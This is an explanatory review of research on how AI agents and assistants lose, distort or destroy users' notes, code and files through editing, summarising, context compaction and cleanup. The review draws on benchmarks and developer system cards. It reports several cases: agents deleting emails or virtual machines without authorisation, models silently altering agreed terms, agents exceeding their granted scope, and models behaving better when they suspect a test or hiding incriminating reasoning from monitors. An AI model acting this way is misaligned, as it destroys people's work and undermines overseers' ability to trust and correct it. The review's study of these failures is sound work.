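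The choice of harness can affect models differently, even within one family. Willison (2026) reports Ronacher's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 make malformed requests to the editing tool in a harness other than Claude Code, which older Claude models didn't do. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models heavily on Claude Code's editing tool. A malformed request normally fails without changing the file, so it poses little danger to anyone's notes. But a model can perform worse at editing in a researcher's harness than in its developer's.

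The tool experiment shows that access to files and Python isn't enough to prevent the losses. It doesn't show what would happen in a well-designed coding agent. The main result is more relevant to people who paste a document into a chat window and ask for a new version, and to agents that rewrite whole files, as some did in the public reports.

### Python code and what surrounds it

Python was the main exception. After 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98 on it, and Microsoft puts the average loss at less than 1%. Models generally did better on repetitive, rigidly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues also suspect that training plays a part. A computer can check whether code works, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right, but they have no comparable check for a page of notes.

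Mara's second model of the delays is written in Python, but the result gives little assurance that her script would survive editing intact. It has forty lines of commented-out code, whereas the researchers selected documents in which comments made up no more than about 10% of the content, and they removed comments from some files while preparing them. An AI model could be excellent at preserving working Python and still drop that block or a to-do note beside it.

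The usual checks on code wouldn't catch the loss either. Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, argues that programmers should run the same automatic checks on a model's work as on a colleague's, such as tests and linters, which look for errors and bad style. This is good advice for working code, and Danjou concedes that a linter wouldn't catch a dose changing from 5 mg to 50 mg. (He also supposes that the losses in the paper occurred with such checks in place, but the researchers' harness had none.) But tests don't run commented-out code, so Mara's script would pass with or without it, and a strict linter might even flag it for removal.

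When models change code repeatedly, they seem to add more clutter than they remove. Vaughan (2026) summarises SlopCodeBench, a test by Orlanski and colleagues in which agents keep modifying the same code and its quality declines. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to write clean code made the first version 34.5% less verbose, but the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without the instruction. The instruction also raised costs by 47.9% and didn't help the code pass more tests. Telling the agents to plan first didn't slow the decline either.

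Vaughan concludes that no prompt can solve the problem, but a trial of two prompts can't establish that. Like *RepoClean*, the result is still evidence against a strong general preference for clean code, since the clutter built up again even after the instruction. It doesn't rule out a preference that appears only when the user asks for a cleanup.

The newest models are much better at large restructuring jobs. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on rewriting the part of a real program that lets several people edit a document at once. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, between the two human engineers at 89 and 96, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5. However, the task is to replace the old design, so an agent can do it very well while deleting all of the previous author's abandoned attempts.

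None of these tests measures how often comments, disabled code and to-do notes survive, but a direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could put two comments of the same length into a script, one explaining how the code works and the other recording a rejected alternative, then ask an agent to fix an unrelated bug. If the agent lost both comments equally often, poor editing would be enough to explain the losses. If it lost mainly the rejected alternative, that would be evidence of a preference for clean final states. Repeating the experiment with the request "clean this up" would show how much the result depends on the wording.

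### Newer models and office files

The newest models in DELEGATE-52 are from March 2026, so its scores are somewhat out of date. The researchers point to rapid progress, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Current models would very likely do better, but the later tests use different documents, so they can't show by how much.

Those tests still find losses. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents editing files in their original formats perform substantially worse when tasks get longer or when they have to preserve the document's structure. Like DELEGATE-52, it doesn't cover vague requests, because its tasks have clear scopes and the agent can't ask the user questions.

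*The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) introduces OfficeEditBench, which tests whether assistants preserve office files while editing them. It includes 50 tasks that the researchers class as easy. On at least four of these, Codex scored 90 out of 100 but failed the strict check. Whether a 90 is good enough depends on what lost the other 10 points. On several other easy tasks, an assistant called Doubao scored 10 where Codex scored 100.

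Text comparison can miss some of this damage because an office file contains more than its visible words. *WordEval* (2026) tests edits to Word documents and finds failures that comparing the text, looking at a screenshot or checking that the task is complete would miss. Skimming the edited document on screen is roughly the same as looking at a screenshot, so an owner who does only that may miss these failures too.

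Greater ability also doesn't guarantee that a model will respect what its user wants. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. The test didn't measure damage to existing material, but a model that silently changes agreed terms may also try to improve a line in someone's notes, and the user wouldn't know to look for the change.

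*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that spoil correct work after someone wrongly blames them for a mistake. A user who can't find a file and accuses the agent of losing it could therefore unintentionally prompt it to damage work that was fine.

The extra checks that Microsoft recommends can also make results worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests Jev, a component that takes over certain decisions from an agent's main model, including whether a result is acceptable. On spreadsheet tasks, having Jev check the results raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60% to 66%, but lowered that of GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, from 88% to 81%. It also lowered the success rates of the other four models tested.

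In one of the spreadsheets, some cells were supposed to stay blank. GPT-6.1 Sol left them blank, but after Jev rejected the result, the model filled them with the word "Keep", which made the answer wrong. Something similar might happen to an unresolved question in Mara's notes, since it too could be unfinished on purpose but look like a defect. In this case, though, the main model changed a correct answer because of the check, and we can't tell from a single case how often that happens.

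## Controlled tests of summarising and polishing

DELEGATE-52 doesn't cover summarising. Researchers test that by comparing a summary's claims with those in the source, asking experts what is missing, or giving an agent the summary without the original and seeing how well the agent works.

### What a summary leaves out

Any summary omits most of its source. This is fairly safe with a finished article, since the author has usually stated the main point several times and a summary can drop the repeats. Rough notes contain less repetition. Mara wrote her objection about dry weeks only once, so a summary that skips that line loses it. A summary also rarely has room for both sides of a contradiction and the reasons for each. If a model picks a side or writes "unclear", Mara loses what she would need to decide. Dead ends, like the failed runs in a notebook, are an obvious thing to cut.

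Summaries may be especially likely to drop casual doubts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts tended to lose conversational hedges (roughly "I guess") more than formal ones (roughly "it is possible that"). People writing to themselves mostly use conversational hedges. Models also had trouble with unusual views in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). They summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on tariffs or on how AI changes life, and every model represented the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than other people's views. A lone dissenting line in a notes file might also be represented poorly, although the study did not test summaries of one person's notes.

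Omissions are hard to find afterwards. A summary can be factually supported and still omit a decision, a quantity or a condition, and the omission leaves nothing in the text to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, *COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of a committee that approved an extension through June 2026. A summary that mentions only the approval is true but omits the deadline.

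Medicine has some of the best measurements, because experts can judge which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its findings for 25 admissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one of them confirmed as clinically meaningful. The average was only 3.3 with a different detection method, so the count depends a good deal on the method used.

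Model judges, which overrated damaged documents in DELEGATE-52, also do badly at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges gave a flawed clinical note a lower score than an otherwise identical note without the flaw. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. A check that used a single call to a model did better than a more elaborate one, but still caught only 36.9% of the flawed notes. A model asked whether a summary is accurate is therefore more likely to catch invented content than lost content.

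### Claims that grow

Summaries can also keep a claim but drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about a study's participants into claims about a whole category of people or things, past tense into present tense, or descriptions into recommendations. One abstract, for example, reported that surgeons could perform a procedure on leg veins safely and successfully in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

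Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 80 had no broad conclusions of these kinds and 20 had at least one. The table shows the share of the 80 that each model broadened and the share of the 20 that it narrowed.

| Model | Broadened, plain request | Broadened, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrowed, plain request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 91% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 76% | 15% |
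| DeepSeek | 36% | 84% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 10% | 15% |

If these changes were random slips, models should broaden and narrow claims about equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly did, but the other three clearly tended to broaden them. (The last column covers only 20 abstracts, so each one counts for 5 percentage points.) Asking for accuracy, the first thing a careful user would try, made this tendency worse in those three models.

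Some of the broader claims are harmless. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a claim, but it would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that specialists write for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the model summaries, while the human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure. University press officers might well have done worse than the specialists.

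The cause is uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to produce them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possibility. The models it tested rated sweeping scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, so they may rate a broad version of a claim as highly as a careful one.

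These models are old by now, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found a similar tendency when it tested whether models preserve a text's degree of certainty when they rephrase it. Most tended to make the text sound more certain. In one case, a small model turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a definite conclusion. When models repeatedly rewrote scientific text, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but with medical text it kept building up. Prompts could reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

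The two studies have conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower there than at 0.7. *From 'May' to 'Is'* reports that always choosing the most likely next word, which is normally what a temperature of 0 means, consistently increased distortion. They could both be right, because the first measured the scope of claims and the second measured their certainty. Either way, setting the temperature to 0 isn't a dependable way to protect a hedge.

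### Instructions lost in compaction

Some of the publicly reported damage happened partly because instructions were lost in compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how this can lead to deletions. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

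The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%). When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the damage, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was still in its context.

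In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such side instructions into long conversations, and summaries kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 user requirements. Differences between the tests help explain the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted instructions that were often unrelated to the conversations, whereas the 269 requirements include descriptions of the program the user wanted, which summaries rarely lose.

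Summaries dropped 6.2% of those descriptions, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. "Add a chart of evening delays" would probably be kept, but "leave the old drafts alone" would be about six times as likely to be dropped. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It doesn't need the instruction about old drafts for that.

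Repeated compaction makes this worse. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. A rule that one summary drops can't return in the next. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

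*TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in only 9.7% of coding-agent sessions, but those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Explicit instructions, at least, seem fairly easy to protect. Wang and colleagues stored them separately and added them back after each summary, which preserved over 90% of them.

### Notes that shrink when a model rewrites them

Some agents keep notes between tasks on what worked and what didn't. One method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite all its notes after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked these notes as an agent worked through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps.

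After 60 tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent with no notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. The model had still followed the method's rules, which required it to produce a new version of its notes.

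Their alternative, called ACE, never asks the model to rewrite the whole. It keeps the notes as a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the agent. An update has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. It reviews the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. It turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.
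4. Ordinary code, not the model, merges them into the list, leaving the other entries as they were.

On AppWorld, an agent without notes averaged 53.3 across two measures of success. An agent that rewrote its notes in full averaged 56.9, and one that used the same method but made small edits averaged 70.3. Small edits also cost less. On a financial task, ACE, which makes small edits, spent 83.6% less on tokens than Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes in full.

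ACE does still periodically delete entries that are close in meaning to another entry. This could put a person's contradictory notes at risk, since "rain causes the evening delays" and "rain can't cause the evening delays" are close in wording and subject. The method's tests didn't involve notes like these.

A later study is less favourable to condensed lessons in any form. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 visual puzzles and let it build up notes from correct solutions. They used 33 puzzles that it could solve without notes at least once in ten attempts. Its average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten rounds. By then, it failed all ten attempts at 13 of the puzzles. In its notes, the model had merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped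 the conditions under which a lesson applied.

Newer models, working as agents with full control of their notes, first gained and then lost ground:

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still ended up doing better than it had without notes, so note-taking can help. But simply keeping the records of earlier attempts often worked as well. On AppWorld, the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks with no notes and 73% with the records. With ACE, it completed 76% when the method had access to correct answers and 65% when it didn't. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents choose between keeping, deleting and condensing their records, the agents mostly kept them, and did about twice as well as agents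 that were forced to condense. Their choice is mild evidence that agents don't generally prefer tidy notes.

A model's notes are only partly like a person's. Both writers later need details that looked unimportant at the time, and a full rewrite puts every line at risk. But an agent's notes are mostly instructions for similar tasks, and researchers can measure their value by how many tasks the agent completes. Mara's notes hold questions she hasn't answered, so no score would drop if they vanished. She can also remember some of what she wrote, as Kidd's idea of marks on the worker would suggest, whereas a model starting a new session has only the text. The collapse is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an assistant rewrites a long file, but poor evidence of how much the file's owner would suffer.

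### Asked only to fix the grammar

Polishing should be safer than summarising because the text doesn't have to get shorter. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

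One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the comparison, but Haiku kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows. It also dropped "perhaps". In another essay, Gemini removed a reference to *Back to the Future* while expanding the text.

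Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The drop in pronouns matters for voice because it usually means fewer sentences about what "I" saw or think.

To compare meaning, the researchers used software that places each text on a map, with similar texts close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. A text's position depends on style as well as content, so distance alone doesn't show that an argument has changed. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, even in grammar edits, but they give only selected examples, not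 a rate.

In the grammar test, the models were told to correct only the grammar, but they also saw the expert's comments, which could cover claims and evidence. Some of the rewriting may have been an attempt to follow those comments. The comments can't explain all of it, since shifts in emotional language were larger without them.

The errors in the essays lean one way, as they did with the broadened scientific claims. A model that was merely bad at copying should make scattered errors, so this pattern suggests that training has biased models toward a certain kind of prose, which may help explain why assistants lose material. But a bias about how sentences sound doesn't imply that the same models are biased toward deleting spare files.

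In a second experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly selected 55 who could use GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, such as to look things up or get advice, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The other 27 had it write much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people without access were with theirs.

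The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no strong opinion about money may have been more inclined to let it write, and would have produced neutral essays anyway. The satisfaction result is harder to dismiss. Heavy users noticed that the voice wasn't theirs but were still satisfied with the essay, which is a concern for anyone relying on users to complain.

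The science summaries made claims stronger but the neutral essays made opinions weaker, so the models do not simply remove doubt. Both changes may bring the text closer to typical published writing, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

### When condensing is worth it

Abdulhai and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) among evidence that models can reduce drafting time. However, heavy users in their own study reported struggling with the writing about as much as people who worked alone. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that plainer, more general statements can make science easier to follow. But *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries of scientific papers can be less readable than the original abstracts.

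Agents also benefit from condensing. Salle and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues concede that long notes add little to tasks that need only a brief instruction or a single rule.

Summaries work best when someone can say in advance what they are for. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes notes that a model takes during support conversations. The researchers checked 522 cases to see whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support worker had promised and were true to the conversation. Mara couldn't yet write such a checklist for her own notes.

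The harm depends heavily on whether the source survives. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, compaction barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because their work was on disk and they could read it again. What they still lost was mostly instructions that existed nowhere else. If an assistant writes its summary of `notes.md` to a new file, Mara may confuse the two files, but she can still find the line about the dry weeks. If it overwrites `notes.md`, she has to rely on her memory for that line.

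Keeping the source doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An owner could likewise work from the summary for months, with no reason to suspect that the original contained more.

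## How developers test and train models to spare users' work

Developers shape what an agent does with leftover work through written instructions and training, and OpenAI has at times used the instructions to ask for tidiness. When it released its Codex agent in May 2025, it also published the system message for codex-1, the model behind the agent, in *Introducing Codex* (2025). A system message is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's request. This one includes an instruction to commit changes, followed by "You must leave your worktree in a clean state." The worktree is the working folder, and the next line of the message is "Only committed code will be evaluated."

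These instructions made sense for that product. Each task ran in a container, a temporary and isolated computer on OpenAI's servers, and users reviewed the result afterwards. If the agent forgot to commit a change, they might never have received it. The agent was supposed to leave the folder clean by saving its work, and the message doesn't mention deleting anything.

But the container held only a copy of the user's repository from GitHub, so it wouldn't have included Mara's notebook, which she never added to Git. An agent that habitually discarded unfamiliar changes there would have done its user very little harm, but on Mara's own computer the same habit could destroy a week's work. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published the same day, gives accidental data destruction as an example of what could go wrong if Codex ran on a user's computer. OpenAI already had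 a version that did, called Codex CLI.

It is unclear whether codex-1 acquired such a habit. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, partly to match human preferences for pull requests, and found that it produced "cleaner patches" than the model it was based on. If the graders in training looked only at commits, loose files would not have affected its reward, just as the vase doesn't affect the robot's. However, OpenAI doesn't say it used this message in training, and "evaluated" may just refer to the user's review. The message shows that OpenAI asked for a clean folder, but it doesn't show that the model prefers one.

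*Codex CLI*, an outside summary of a prompt for the local version, describes similar instructions for the agent to check `git status` and remove scratch files, then use `git diff` to find and remove inline comments it has added. Both steps are meant to clean up the agent's own leftovers, but neither command shows who made a change. In Mara's folder, `git status` would list her notebook as an untracked file, just like a scratch file, and `git diff` would show her disabled second model as newly added comments. The agent would have to remember which files and comments were its own, and after a compaction it might not.

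OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a much more protective prompt. The prompt includes a warning that the worktree may contain uncommitted changes, and the model must never revert changes it didn't make unless the user explicitly asks. The model should ignore unrelated changes in other files, but if unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop immediately and ask the user. It must not run `git reset --hard` unless the user requests or approves it.

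An agent that obeyed these rules wouldn't have thrown away the Cursor user's unrelated changes in order to make a pull request. The rules would protect Mara less reliably, because an agent could take "clean this up" as an explicit request.

### Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone

OpenAI also tried to fix the problem through training, as its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests.) The card warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands, including `git clean` and `git reset --hard`. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task.

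During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them. Suppose the agent is renaming a variable throughout a user's script, and the script stops working because the user adds a few lines with the old name. The agent could fix it by restoring its own last version, which would delete the user's lines, or by adapting its changes to theirs. Only the second would earn the reward. OpenAI also changed the prompt in Codex CLI so that the agent would discuss conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

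This serves the same purpose as the side-effect penalties described earlier but covers only one kind of damage, so nobody has to measure how much the whole folder has changed.

The observation behind the training has several possible explanations. An agent may revert a user's edits because it tends to tidy anything that looks out of place, because the edits break its work and keep it from finishing, or because it mistakes them for its own errors. Comparing these cases with harmless edits in unrelated files would help, since those edits wouldn't interfere with the agent's task. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison.

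### When the task is to undo something

To check whether the training worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. Because the training and the test both involve users' edits, a model may do better on the test than it would at protecting other material.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds two measures from a harder test. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

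| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

In the harder test, the agent has to undo its own changes after a long and difficult session without touching a simulated user's changes. OpenAI doesn't define the two measures exactly, but "perfect reversion" seems to mean that the agent undid all of its own work and nothing else. "User work preserved" seems to mean that the user's changes survived, whether or not the agent undid all of its own.

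GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work. The two tests require different things. During an ordinary task, an agent can spare the user's edits by leaving them alone. But if Mara asks her agent to undo everything it did this afternoon in a script she has also been editing, it has to delete its own lines, which are mixed up with hers. It could reverse its edits one at a time, or it could run `git reset --hard`, which is much quicker but would also wipe out her notes since Monday.

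An agent that did nothing would presumably have preserved all of the user's work, so the score of 0.08 suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex usually damaged that work while trying to undo its own. It had been rewarded in training for not reverting a user's edits, but this apparently didn't carry over to a task that required it to revert its own. It may also have lost track of who had written what, since the sessions were long.

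The prompts may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI later disclosed that it had tested and released its earlier models with extra cautious prompting to prevent overwriting. This would have raised only the first score if it was used only on the ordinary tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI trained its agents by rewarding them for reverting their own changes while protecting simulated user work. The score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 to 0.52 for GPT-5.5, but the score for preserving user work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If the scores are shares of sessions, and a perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, then GPT-5.4 perfectly undid its own changes in about a third of the sessions where it spared the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine in ten. The new training therefore seems to have mostly taught the model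 to finish undoing its own work. GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in roughly 43% of all the sessions, which OpenAI had chosen for being hard.

Mara's request is probably closer to the harder test, because OpenAI lists both cleanup and reverting files as tasks that lead agents to delete things. Even so, a good score wouldn't show that an agent can handle her request, because in the test the agent should keep everything the user wrote. Mara presumably wants some of her own files deleted, and the agent has to work out which ones.

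### Three machines nobody named

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a destructive-action test in which testers placed a user's changes and data in the agent's way, then checked whether they survived and whether the agent completed its task. The test was run without extra prompting to be cautious. OpenAI wanted training alone to teach the new models to avoid overwriting users' data, while also making them more autonomous.

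| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The combined measure is better than avoidance alone because an agent that refused to touch any file would score 1 for avoidance but 0 on the combined measure. Sol spared the planted data in 83% of cases, but spared it and did the job properly in only 44%. In the 39% of cases where it spared the data but didn't do the job properly, the user would have kept their own work but would have had to redo the agent's.

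The results for undoing work no longer appear in that part of the card, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 improved on the 0.57.

OpenAI also tested how the model would behave in real coding sessions. It took conversations between its employees and earlier models, cut each one off before the last turn, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls, so neither could delete anything real. A monitor model then rated each continuation for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

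Sol rarely reached level 3, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes this to overeagerness and to permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything the user hasn't explicitly and unambiguously ruled out. The effect could be stronger when the system message emphasised persistence. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex tells the model to persist until it has handled the task completely.

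In one case from actual internal use, an employee had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of projects. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the employee objected.

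In this cleanup, Sol seems to have been determined to complete its task and careless about scope. When it couldn't find the three machines it was supposed to delete, it deleted three others, as if what mattered was deleting three machines. A preference for clean final states explains this poorly, since it might have led Sol to remove extra machines that looked abandoned. The same month, GPT-5.6 also wiped some users' home directories, which OpenAI attributed to a mixed-up variable.

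OpenAI found that Sol's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did. That made destructive behaviour easier for a monitor to detect, but it doesn't mean that the behaviour was more common.

### GPT-6 Astra at work

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measured how often models took destructive actions in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales programs. Testers designed the tasks to invite mistakes, using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but always left a safe way to finish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%.

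When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, which tells the model when to get the user's approval, the rate fell to 0.0% for Sol as well. The policy also reduced unintended outcomes of all kinds, from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. So a written rule about asking can prevent a good deal of damage by a model that otherwise tends to act without approval. The rule presumably works best when the agent can identify an action as destructive, such as deleting a customer's record. An agent shortening Mara's notes might not identify that as destructive.

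OpenAI also repeated the simulation of employees' coding sessions, this time with 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 or above 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) correctly summarises this as roughly half as many flags for Astra, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But none of the four examples OpenAI published from Astra's flagged cases involves deletion. They include using a password-like token without permission and changing a safeguard.

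The monitor would also have to classify a loss as a fault. If it treated "clean this up" as permission to delete Mara's drafts, it wouldn't flag the deletion as misaligned, so the deletion wouldn't be among the 34.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the sessions in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check accounts only for suspicions that the models wrote down, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its deletions would therefore be less dependable with Astra.

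Someone who wants to know whether an agent will delete their notes needs tests on everyday tasks that resemble their own. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* strongly objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks. That objection may be right, but it matters less for this narrower question.

Tests of longer-running work were less reassuring. OpenAI gave "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, a series of related tasks in the same environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without the user announcing it, so the agent had to infer them from records and earlier decisions. It exceeded its scope in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. These violations were moderate, such as editing a shared document, and none was severe.

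The agents did much better when someone told them about a change. In another test, where circumstances changed partway through a single task, they passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. OpenAI describes the four failures as somewhat ambiguous. The numbers are small, but they fit the prediction that losses from misread scope should become much rarer once the owner spells out the scope. If Mara's agent has been working in her folder all day, she should probably repeat which files it may touch before she asks it to tidy up.

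### The same model can score 1% or 20%

Anthropic has also tested its models for destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases in a Claude Code setting, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. This test used prefilling, in which testers write the start of a model's output and the model must continue it. In another test, the final version of Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

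A prefilled test can put the model in a situation it might rarely have reached by itself, so it is a better measure of whether the model can change course than of how often it goes wrong. An owner who saw only one of these figures could conclude that Mythos Preview was very safe or that it was alarming, depending on the figure. The figures also don't show whether Anthropic's models are better or worse than OpenAI's, because the two companies' tests differ.

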